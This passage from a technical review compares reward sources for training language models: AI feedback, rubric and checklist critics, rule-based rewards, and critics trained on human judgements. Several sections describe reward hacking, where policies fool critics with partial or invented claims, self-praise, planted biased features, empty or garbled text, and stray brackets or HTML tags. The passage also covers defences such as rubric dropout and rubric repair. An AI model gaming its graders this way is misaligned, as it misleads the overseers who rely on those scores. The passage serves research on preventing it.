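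*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Archit Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) challenged much of the other work on RLAIF. Many open-source projects first fine-tuned a model on answers written by GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preferences expressed by GPT-4. The second stage improved the model, and the projects credited AI feedback. But GPT-4 is much stronger than GPT-3.5, so the gain might have come from bringing in a better teacher. To check, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on answers written by GPT-4, with no feedback stage. These models did better than the ones trained in both stages. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the difference in strength between the teacher (GPT-3.5) and the critic (GPT-4) accounted for nearly all of the apparent benefit of the feedback stage.

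GPT-4 was also the judge in those tests, and it may have favoured models that had learned to write like it. That weakens the claim that plain imitation is better, but a gain still can't be credited to the training method if a change of teacher would also produce it. This objection applies less to Google's experiment, where people were the judges and feedback helped even when the labelling model was no stronger than the policy. That result matters most to frontier developers. A small laboratory can copy GPT-4's answers, but a company training the strongest model has nothing better to copy, so it needs feedback that can improve a model beyond its teachers.

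### Rubrics and checklists against reward models

Lambert explains that AI feedback began with pairwise preferences and that researchers later adapted the same kind of grading to rubric rewards. In its main experiment, Google trained both policies on a reward model and changed only the source of the labels. Using a rubric raises a different question because it also changes the form of the judgement, from one overall preference to a list of separate checks.

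Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Apple compared checklists with existing reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). They had a language model turn each instruction into a checklist. The checklist for a short Spanish translation might include "Is the answer in Spanish?" and "Is it under fifty words?". Qwen2.5-72B scored every answer on every item, and small programs also checked the items that code could test, such as a word limit. They used the combined scores to choose a better and a worse answer to each prompt, then trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer the better one. They trained other copies of the model on pairs chosen by the reward models.

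Checklist training was the only method that improved the model on all five benchmarks. It raised the share of FollowBench tasks in which the model satisfied every constraint by 4 percentage points, the InFoBench score by 6 points and the Arena-Hard win rate by 3 points. The first two test whether an answer obeys detailed instructions, which is what a checklist measures. Language models grade all three, but a fourth benchmark, IFEval, is graded by fixed programs, so the improvement there can't come from a judge that shares the critic's preferences. However, the critic was ten times the size of the policy and much larger than the reward models. As in Sharma and colleagues' objection, part of the advantage may therefore come from the stronger grader rather than the checklist.

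Gunjal and colleagues made a narrower comparison, between two kinds of critic feedback. Their medical policy scored about 30% higher, in relative terms, on the HealthBench benchmark when it trained on rubric scores than when it trained on a critic's single overall mark. This is evidence that written criteria make a critic more useful, but it doesn't show whether either critic would beat a reward model fitted to human preferences. The evaluation has some human input because physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, though a language model applies them.

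*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) compares a critic that reasons at length with the two usual sources of reward, an ordinary reward model and a checking program. The researchers, mostly at Meta, first used reinforcement learning to train a language model to judge answers, rewarding correct verdicts. This critic then compared several of the policy's answers at once, and its judgements became the policy's reward. The researchers argue that an ordinary reward model is easy to exploit because it outputs a number without reasoning first, while a checking program fails when the right answer is hard to obtain or can take many forms. They report that their method beat both alternatives on maths and physics problems, and also on instructions that no program can check.

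A reasoning critic doesn't need a written rubric. Aggarwal and colleagues treat rubric grading as a special case in which someone spells out criteria that the critic would otherwise work out itself. They trained their judge on-policy, meaning on the kind of answers the policy was producing, and it was a better source of reward than a prompted GPT-OSS-120B, which is a larger model. A developer that relies on a prompted critic, as Google seems to, may therefore be giving up some quality so that it can edit the instructions at any time.

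OpenAI's o3 marked the maths and physics answers, many of which were long formulas that can be written in several equivalent ways. To justify this choice, the team collected 168 cases in which o3 and a standard checking program disagreed, and had people decide which was right. o3 was right in 94% of them, which is a good reason to trust it over the program. The test didn't measure how often both made the same mistake, since the sample contained only disagreements.

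### Adding written rules to a human reward model

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) is the closest published work to RL*F that includes a clean experiment. OpenAI already had a reward model for helpfulness, fitted to human preferences. The company also wanted the policy to refuse dangerous requests briefly and politely while answering harmless ones, so it used a critic to add this goal to the reward.

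Staff broke the safety policy into short propositions that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "says that it can't comply" and "is judgemental towards the user". Which ones are desirable depends on the request. A request for help with a crime calls for a firm refusal, a message about self-harm calls for a sympathetic one, and a harmless question calls for a full answer. For each proposition i, the critic gives the probability φᵢ that it is true of the answer. The total reward is:

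R(x, y) = r_help(x, y) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

OpenAI fitted the weights wᵢ instead of choosing them by hand. It generated answers of known quality, such as an ideal refusal, a refusal that lectures the user and an answer that complies with a dangerous request. It then adjusted the weights to minimise this loss over pairs of a better and a worse answer:

max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

The loss is zero only when the better answer's total reward is at least one point higher. Suppose the helpfulness reward model gives 2.0 to an answer that explains how to commit the crime and 0.5 to a polite refusal. For the loss to be zero, the rules must then add at least 2.5 points more to the refusal than to the other answer. OpenAI fits the weights to the total reward, so they would grow if the helpfulness scores were twice as spread out. OpenAI can refit the weights quickly after a policy change because there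 are few of them.

OpenAI trained one policy on the helpfulness reward alone, one on a reward model that also used human labels for safety, and one on the helpfulness reward plus the rules. People then judged the answers.

| Reward | Not unsafe | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model alone | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
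| With critic-graded rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it is high only if both are. The policy trained with human safety labels gave no unsafe answers on this test, but it refused about one harmless request in seven. The rules removed more than half of the unsafe answers that the helpfulness reward allowed, but increased refusals by about one point. OpenAI's automated evaluation also gave the rules the highest F1 score, but reversed the order of the other two policies.

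This is good evidence for adding a critic to a human reward model, and because people judged the results, it doesn't depend on one language model's evaluation of another. It's less clear what it shows about critics in general. The human labels and the written rules may not have expressed exactly the same policy, and raters who are unsure what the policy allows will often prefer a refusal. More precise instructions to the raters might have narrowed the gap. OpenAI also didn't report results for a model trained on the rules alone, which would have shown how much the helpfulness reward model contributed. DeepMind had tried a similar combination in 2022 with a model called Sparrow, using people to label violations of each rule and training a separate reward model on those labels. *AutoRule* notes that this also reduced violations.

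Writing good rules takes expertise, and *AutoRule* is a method for extracting them from preference data. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, explains why one answer in a labelled pair is better than the other. It then turns its explanations of 256 such pairs into rules and merges duplicates, leaving 1% to 2% of the original list. During training, a small Llama model checks each answer against the rules. Multiplying the share of rules satisfied by ten puts it on a similar scale to the reward model's score.

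A Llama-3-8B policy trained this way won 21.6% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, after correcting for length. The best policy trained on the reward model without rules won 16.8%. On held-out prompts from the training data, the difference was only about one point. OpenAI models judged both tests. The preference labels behind the reward model also came from a language model, so the experiment combined two kinds of machine feedback and used no human feedback.

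In the ablation, the researchers removed one part of the method at a time. In the main run, the critic accepted a rule as satisfied only if the answer was also concise. Without that condition, the win rate fell to 16.5%, no better than with the reward model alone. Most of the gain in win rate therefore seems to have come from requiring concise answers, with little from the rules themselves. This fits the argument that a critic is most useful when the developer knows what a reward model overrates and writes a criterion to counter it.

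Over two passes through the training data, two of the policies trained without rules began to lose quality after step 52, while the policy trained with rules held steady. A third policy without rules, whose training settings were chosen to limit length, also held steady on prompts like those in the training data, but on AlpacaEval 2.0 it stayed about 5 points behind the policy with rules. Each of these measurements used only 128 prompts, so small differences between checkpoints mean little.

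### Judges that can veto an answer

Adding a critic's score to the reward lets a very high score from the reward model outweigh a broken rule. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta avoid this in *The Perfect Blend* (2024) with a "mixture of judges". Each kind of prompt has its own reward model and its own set of judges. Some judges are programs that compare a maths answer with the known one or run unit tests on code. Others are language models that look for false claims, unsafe content or needless refusals. Each judge decides whether an answer meets a constraint instead of giving it a score. The training algorithm makes an answer more likely only if it meets every constraint and scores well with the reward model.

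Meta calls this constrained optimisation. The decision is made separately for every answer, so it works like a gate. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on reward models, it improved the policy by 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2, 12.5% on Arena-Hard and smaller amounts on maths and coding. The coding results are more informative than the first two because they are decided by unit tests rather than language models. In coding, the ordinary method led to severe reward hacking as training went on, and the version with judges didn't.

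It is hard to say how much the judges contributed to this, because Meta also gave each kind of task its own reward model and training settings. This prevents, for example, a preference for chatty answers from affecting maths tasks. The coding result most clearly suggests that the judges helped, because a failed test is direct evidence that the reward model has overrated an answer.

Tao and colleagues tested the choice between a sum and a gate more directly. In their method, HERO, a program sorts maths answers into two score bands and a reward model ranks the answers within each band. The reward model learned from maths answers checked by a program rather than from human preferences, so the experiment tests how to combine a strict grader with a lenient one, but doesn't test human feedback itself. All the policies in the table started from the same version of Qwen3-4B and trained on 2,000 problems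 whose answers a program could check.

| Reward | Average on four easy-to-check tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Program alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum, best of three weights | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Separate bands | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Separate bands, with more weight on uncertain prompts | 62.0 | 73.2 |

A program graded the easy tests, and GPT-4o graded HardVerify-Math, whose 250 problems have answers that programs often misjudge. GPT-4o was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer was equivalent, so its own preferences could have little effect on the grades.

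Tao and colleagues say that simply adding the two rewards often destabilises training. The final scores support a milder conclusion, that adding them did little harm but failed to use the reward model's information. The best of the three weighted sums matched the program alone, and the worst scored only 2.4 points lower on the easy tests and 0.6 lower on the hard one. Using the reward model's information in separate bands gained about 8 points on the hard test, before any extra weighting.

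Most of the benefit came from ranking the answers that the program had failed. Ranking these while giving every passed answer the same score raised the result on hard problems from 62.2 to 68.4. The ranking lets the policy learn from prompts whose answers all fail, and it can place correct answers that the program wrongly rejected above incorrect ones. A reward model ten times larger gave no clear improvement.

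The benefit also depended on the training problems. With 2,000 problems whose answers the program couldn't reliably check, HERO scored 59.0 on HardVerify-Math, against 59.2 for the reward model alone and 58.4 for the program alone. Building a reward around the program's verdicts helps much less when those verdicts are unreliable, which is a concern for RL*F, where neither grader is as strict as a maths checker.

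Training became unstable when the policy trained on the reward model alone with these hard-to-check problems. The average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Over the same period, accuracy on a standard maths test fell from about 75% at step 50 to less than 20%, and by step 150 it was practically zero. The main results list 79.6% on that test for a policy trained on the same reward and the same kind of problem, so that score presumably comes from a checkpoint before the collapse. Comparisons between rewards can depend a great deal on when the researchers stop training.

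### Sending only some comparisons to people

A developer can also mix human and machine feedback before there is any reward, by having people label some pairs of answers and a language model label the rest. Each pair gets only one label. The difficulty is choosing which pairs people should label.

For *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected about 10,000 pairs of responses labelled by both people and a language model. They made many different mixtures of the two sets of labels, fitted a reward model to each mixture and measured its accuracy. They used these results to train a separate model that predicts a reward model's accuracy from which kinds of pairs had human labels. This let them search for a promising way to divide the labelling between people and the language model without fitting a new reward model each time.

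Miranda and colleagues selected mixtures of human and machine labels that produced reward models 7% to 13% more accurate on RewardBench than reward models trained only on human or only on machine labels. RewardBench is a set of answer pairs whose better answer is already known, which makes it a fairer test than asking another language model to judge. When the reward models chose the best of several answers, those trained on mixtures had a smaller advantage of 2% to 3%. The study did not test the reward models in reinforcement learning.

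People's labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. This is probably because the language model is usually right on easy prompts, while a hurried rater may do no better than the model on very hard ones. A reward model trained only on human labels can therefore be worse than one trained on a mix in which people label only the pairs where they help most.

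The share of labelling that people must do depends on the data. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) has a language model label everything first and fits a reward model to the labels. It then uses the reward model's scores to find pairs that the language model has probably mislabelled, sends those to people, and repeats the process. On HH-RLHF and a set of Reddit summaries, this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. HH-RLHF is an easy test, because so many of its human labels are doubtful. The method also depends on mislabelled pairs having unusual scores. If a language model consistently favours long answers, a reward model fitted to its labels will learn the same bias, and its scores won't reveal the mistakes.

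Both methods reduce the human effort spent on labelling, but they leave a reward model as the only grader during training. The alternative is to build the human judgements into the critic.

### Training critics on human judgements

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses human preferences to choose which of a critic's comments to train on. In its method, Critic-RM, a Llama model writes several critiques of each answer and ends each critique with a score from 1 to 10. The answers come in pairs, and in most pairs people have already chosen the better one. A pair stays in the training data only if the preferred answer has the higher average score. The same Llama model then either ranks the remaining critiques and keeps the best or merges them into a summary.

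A single model learns both to write these critiques and to score an answer after reading one. The two skills need different amounts of training, because the model benefits from seeing many critiques but soon overfits when it learns scores from the same pairs. Yu and colleagues therefore train it on critiques alone at first and shift towards scores in the last pass through the data. The model can also write several critiques of one answer and average the resulting scores. It was 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and prompted critics on benchmarks where the better answer is known, so no other language model had to judge the results.

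Filtering by human labels discards the pairs on which the person and the critic disagree. This usefully removes some labelling mistakes, but it also removes pairs in which the person noticed something the critic missed, and the critic had the most to learn from those.

Training a critic on preference labels alone can also reward bad reasoning. There are only two possible verdicts, so a critic that guesses will be right half the time, and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human critiques to reduce this problem. Because these are expensive, it combines 12,000 pairs that have human critiques with 48,000 that have only a preference label.

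They first trained a helper model to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make, using the human critiques as examples. A second helper compares the critic's text with the list and marks each point as covered, missing or wrong. With m points covered, u missing and e wrong, the critique's quality is:

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a critique covers three points, misses one and gets one wrong, q is 6/9, or about 0.67. A false statement lowers q more than an omission does. The critic's reward is 0 if it chooses the wrong answer, and 1 plus a multiple of q if it chooses the right one. The reward ignores q when the verdict is wrong because the critic could otherwise learn to write impressive text without judging correctly. When all of its attempts at a pair are wrong, the program shows it which points it missed, without revealing the right verdict, and lets it try again. The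 helpers also work on pairs that no person has critiqued, so 12,000 human critiques can influence training on all 60,000 pairs. After training, the critic works without the helpers.

A critic built on Qwen3-4B averaged 69.2% accuracy across seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9% for one trained on preference labels alone and 62.9% before training. A critic built on the larger Gemma3-12B improved in the same way. Li and colleagues then used Gemma critics to train a small Qwen policy for 100 steps.

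| Policy | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Trained with a critic that learned from labels | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Trained with a critic that also learned from human critiques | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

Language models judge the responses in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with GPT-5.5 as the judge for Arena-Hard. IFEval is more informative because it uses fixed programs to check whether the policy followed its instructions. The critic trained only on labels raised the policy's scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard but slightly lowered its IFEval score. Two earlier methods of learning from human critiques had the same effect. Only the EnGRICH critic improved all three scores.

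Benchmark accuracy rose as Li and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from none to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000, but the human critiques may not account for all of the improvement. Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model, turned the critiques into the lists of points that the helpers learned from, so each increase also gave the helpers more of Qwen3.7-Max's work. A control in which Qwen3.7-Max wrote its own lists without seeing a human critique would separate the two effects.

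Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, avoid this problem because their main method has no stronger teacher. Their data includes a sentence or two from the rater on why one answer is better. They run two copies of the same model and show this explanation to only one, so any advantage that copy has must come from what the rater wrote. The other copy writes a judgement, and training moves its word probabilities towards those of the copy that read the explanation.

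Training with raters' explanations had the largest effects on questions of taste and emphasis. A 30-billion-parameter critic trained this way was more accurate than one trained only to reach the right verdict, scoring 80.5% against 74.1% on chat answers and 79.2% against 71.8% on factual reliability. It scored lower on one of the two maths tests, 84.2% against 87.4%, and the same on the other. Hong and colleagues explain that in maths everyone knows what to look for, so a critic mainly needs practice in checking. With a chat answer, the hard part is deciding which qualities matter, and raters name those qualities in their explanations. In one example, the critic was going to judge a story on originality, but the rater's comment about verifiable details shifted its focus towards correctness.

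These results are somewhat surprising because people in Wu's experiment readily justified answers they hadn't chosen. But an explanation can contain something true about the answers even if it is a poor account of why someone chose one of them. Averaged over thousands of pairs, these explanations appear to be enough to teach a critic what people tend to care about.

Hong and colleagues compared the critics using a tournament, because training a policy with each one would have required several full reinforcement learning runs. A separate model wrote eight answers to each creative-writing prompt, and the critic compared them in pairs, eliminating one from each pair until a single answer was left. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winners with reference answers. It chose 63.2% of the winners picked by the critic that had learned from explanations, and 55.6% of those picked by the critic trained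 on verdicts. The tournament is a less demanding test of a critic than reinforcement learning, because none of the answers came from a policy trained to score well with that critic.

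## Experiments that train a model hard against a critic

In reinforcement learning, a policy has hundreds of training steps to find outputs that its critic overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw the reference reward peak and then fall in their 2022 tests of reward models. Later researchers adapted that design to critics. They train the policy against a weaker grader, score saved copies of it with a better one, and look for the point where the two scores diverge.

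### A weak critic and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model four times, using a weak critic and a strong critic in both medicine and science. Every run made five passes through the training prompts with a light KL penalty (β = 0.01). On the untrained policy's answers, the weak critic, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of the three-model reference panel on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. The strong critic, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields.

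The proxy reward can rise because the answers improve or because the policy learns to trigger the critic's mistakes. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit. They graded its answers to 300 test prompts in each field every 25 training steps. For each criterion, N is 1 if the critic credits it now but did not at the previous check, and J is 1 if all three panel models reject it. With w as the criterion's weight:

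exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

Suppose the critic newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%.

| Field | Weak critic, start → end | Strong critic, range over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak critic, the proxy reward rose sharply while the reference reward levelled off. With the strong critic, the two stayed close together.

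The exploitation rate is hard to interpret on its own. If a critic's verdict on a criterion varies at random, the critic will sometimes credit the criterion at one check after rejecting it at the last, and the formula counts that as new credit. The rate can then rise just because real improvement slows and random changes make up a larger share of the new credit. But random changes can't explain why the weak critic's scores kept rising after the panel's scores had stopped.

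HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, support the same conclusion. The medical policy trained with the weak critic peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The one trained with the strong critic rose to about 0.32 and stayed there. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher reference rewards, but with the weak critic their exploitation rates also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points.

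### Three ways of crediting a criterion wrongly

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the critic gave new credit that the whole panel rejected. One language model explained each mistake from the graders' comments, and another sorted the explanations into three main types:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the critic accepted only some of them. For example, an answer that names a drug but gives no dose might pass a criterion that requires both.
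- In 35%, the critic credited something the answer never stated. An answer that recommends paracetamol instead of ibuprofen might get credit for explaining that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys.
- In 29%, the critic accepted a related idea or the right general topic. A paragraph about blood pressure might pass a criterion that asks for a specific target.

The critic made the first kind of mistake even though its instructions said to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part. The weak critic gave about seven times as much wrong credit as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types of mistake were almost the same for both critics and barely changed during training, so the policy doesn't seem to have relied on one trick. An answer that touches briefly on many topics could benefit from all three types.

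The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, using macro-F1, the average of a grader's F1 scores on passes and on fails. The panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong critic 80, and the weak critic 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong critic did about as well as the panel members, so some of the credit that the panel rejected may have been deserved. The weak critic scored only a few points lower than the strong one, yet training on them had very different results. A small difference in accuracy on ordinary answers can matter a great deal once training rewards a policy for exploiting the critic's errors.

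### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults that the rubrics leave out by having the three panel models compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. For the medical policy trained with the strong critic, the panel models preferred the answer from after training on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the answer from before training on 78.4% when they did not.

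| Quality, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Overall quality fell in all four runs, but it fell less when the model was trained with the strong critic. The drop was 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. Even the best of the four policies, the science model trained with the strong critic, won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the untrained model.

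The likely cause is that rubrics mostly list things to include. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that reward being correct or avoiding faults. After training, the policy satisfied 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, but its share of the correctness and fault criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The medical answers became 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims. Rubric writers can easily list facts that a good answer should mention, but they would struggle to list every way it could be wrong, so a policy usually gains by adding more. This evidence is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train another policy on rebalanced rubrics.

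The prompt for the judges without the rubric made conciseness one of five qualities to score and told them to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The trained policy might have scored higher under a different prompt, and no people took part in the comparison. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste. The policy's gain on HealthBench doesn't contradict that drop, because HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, with 76% of their weight on things to include.

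### Planting a bias in the critic

An ordinary critic has many biases at once, so it's difficult to tell which one a policy has exploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets round this by adding a known bias to the reward:

reward = clean score + α × b

The clean score comes from a critic with a rubric. A second critic sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 if it doesn't. For example, if the feature is self-praise and α is 0.5, an answer with a clean score of 0.4 gets a total of 0.9 if it praises itself. The researchers tried four features on two sets of prompts, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for both critics.

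They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had each passed a threshold. The choice of thresholds is arbitrary, so they tried twelve pairs and took the most common starting step.

| Planted preference | Start of hacking, instruction following | Start of hacking, health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
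| Phrases of blessing | None seen | Step 68 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A particular layout | Step 301 | None seen |

The policy exploited features earlier if they already tended to appear in successful answers. The researchers measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. In the instruction-following runs, the ratio was 1.09 for the particular words and 0.53 for self-praise. When a feature often accompanies successful answers, training reinforces both together. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, so the policy took much longer to exploit it. This pattern is rough because there were only six hacked runs, but the order stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

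Once the policy had found a feature, its use usually increased by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the layout, which the policy could produce only 66% of the time even when directly prompted to. A developer who ran a 400-step trial would have seen no hacking through self-praise.

Self-praise also hurt performance the most. On HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 42.8 and one trained on the clean score reached 47.4. The policy that learned to use particular words scored 44.4, the one that learned to use phrases of blessing scored 43.2, and the one that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1. On a test of instruction following, all three hacked policies scored below the untrained model.

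Arena-Hard scores could have hidden the problem, because the self-praising policy from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5 and the policy trained without the planted bias scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the language model judge gave higher scores to some of the same habits.

A bonus of 0.5 is probably much larger than most natural biases, which would take longer to exploit. The clean score also comes from a language model, so it may have biases that this method can't detect.

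### Fooling a critic that has the right answer

Critics make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers when they have a reference answer, but a policy can still learn to fool them. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied this in mathematics. Programs that compare a result with the known answer almost never accepted a wrong one, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average, often because of how they were written. Huang and colleagues therefore had a small language model recheck every answer the program rejected. The trained policy averaged 57.3% on six maths tests when an ordinary DeepSeek model did the rechecking, compared with 55.0% with the program alone.

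Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned a checker of the same size. On answers that the program had rejected, it recognised 62% of the right ones, up from 49%, and was less likely to pass a wrong one. But it was worse as a training reward, and the best policy trained with it averaged only 55.6%. They found that some fine-tuned checkers classified ordinary answers more accurately than ordinary models did but were easier to hack.

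Answers made of empty characters or garbled text easily fooled every checker tested that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Checkers that give a verdict directly were much more robust, and a policy trained with one of them showed no reward hacking. Aggarwal and colleagues, by contrast, got better results by training on a critic that reasons. Both findings could be right, because reasoning helps a critic follow a difficult solution but may also give strange text more chances to mislead it.

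Training hard against a critic can severely reduce a model's accuracy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on school maths problems. The critic, another small Qwen model, was given the right answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. Without a penalty to restrain the policy, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In these experiments, policies learned to get undeserved high scores by adding excessive brackets and new HTML tags.

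### Stronger critics and groups of critics

The simplest remedy is a stronger critic, though it costs more. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a stronger critic greatly reduced wrong credit and roughly halved the loss of overall quality, but it couldn't penalise faults that the rubric left out.

A strong critic needn't be very large, though. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90% to 91% of criteria, nearly as often as the 120-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has more total parameters than GPT-OSS-20B, agreed on only 62% in medicine because it marked many criteria as met that the panel judged unmet. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train policies against either model, and Huang and colleagues' results are a reason not to choose a critic by agreement alone. A developer should also test the critic on nonsense, empty answers and self-praising answers.

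Another approach is to combine several graders. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that averaged several reward models or merged their parameters. One of the papers it cites, by Eisenstein and colleagues, reports in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of three frontier models is a group of critics of this kind, but they used it only for evaluation. Running it on every training answer would be expensive. Their weak and strong critics also made mistakes in the same proportions, which suggests that a group of critics would make many of the same mistakes. Requiring all of them to agree would remove mistakes that only one makes, but not the mistakes they share.

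### Hiding part of the rubric

Rubric dropout makes a single critic harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria at that step, because GRPO compares their scores with one another, and scores based on different criteria wouldn't be comparable. The critic still grades each answer against the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra critic calls.

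Averaged over many steps, dropout doesn't change which answers the reward favours. It mainly adds noise, and more of it when an answer's lead depends on a single criterion. If each criterion has a probability f of being absent, and an answer leads its group by dₖ weighted points on criterion k, the variance that dropout adds to the answer's total lead is:

f(1 − f) × Σ dₖ²

Suppose one answer leads by six points on one criterion, and another leads by one point on each of six. At f = 0.5, the lead averages three points for both, but its variance is 9 for the first and 1.5 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvement than from a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation of their results.

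Researchers trained Qwen3 policies on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. Every 20 steps, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much as GPT-4o-mini, to produce a reference score on benchmarks outside the training data. With the full rubric, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's reference score peaked at around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it rose to 72%. Late in the science run, every answer reached the length limit.

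| Share of criteria left out (8-billion-parameter policy) | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were left out, and 21.5 points when none were. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what matters. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

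The peaks matter more to a developer than the late averages. An ordinary science run stopped at its peak scored 67.5, about ten points above the late average with dropout. Part of that advantage is luck, because a peak is the best of many noisy measurements, but luck probably doesn't explain all ten points. Dropout is most useful when a developer can't tell where the peak is.

It also matters which criteria are dropped. If two are nearly the same, removing one leaves the other to reward the same trick. Yang, Guo and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping them together. They also tested an existing method that does roughly the opposite, giving more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ. Its late average in medicine was 27.0, below the ordinary run's 28.2. The criteria given more weight may be the ones the policy is learning to game.

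### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RubricArmor, a method that looks for omissions in a rubric before training starts. A stronger critic or dropout would leave those omissions in place. A language model writes an answer meant to get full marks under the rubric despite a serious fault. The critic confirms the full marks, and a separate judge confirms the fault. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the faulty answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still there. The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

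In one example, the rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the repaired rubric also checked the city's location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. Rubrics written in one go ranked 70.1% of the pairs correctly, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out a complete bad answer, perhaps because many of the faults it imagined weren't real. The repaired rubrics weren't much longer, so the gain didn't come from adding more criteria.

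Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies with 3 to 7 billion parameters on rubrics for about 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. They call this indirect evidence that it reduces reward hacking, which is fair, because they compared finished policies and didn't report how a reference reward changed during training. GPT-4.1 also judged every comparison. A policy may find faults that the attacking model missed, and if the quality judge wrongly labels a good feature as a fault, the repair will add that error to the rubric.

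### Penalising steep rewards

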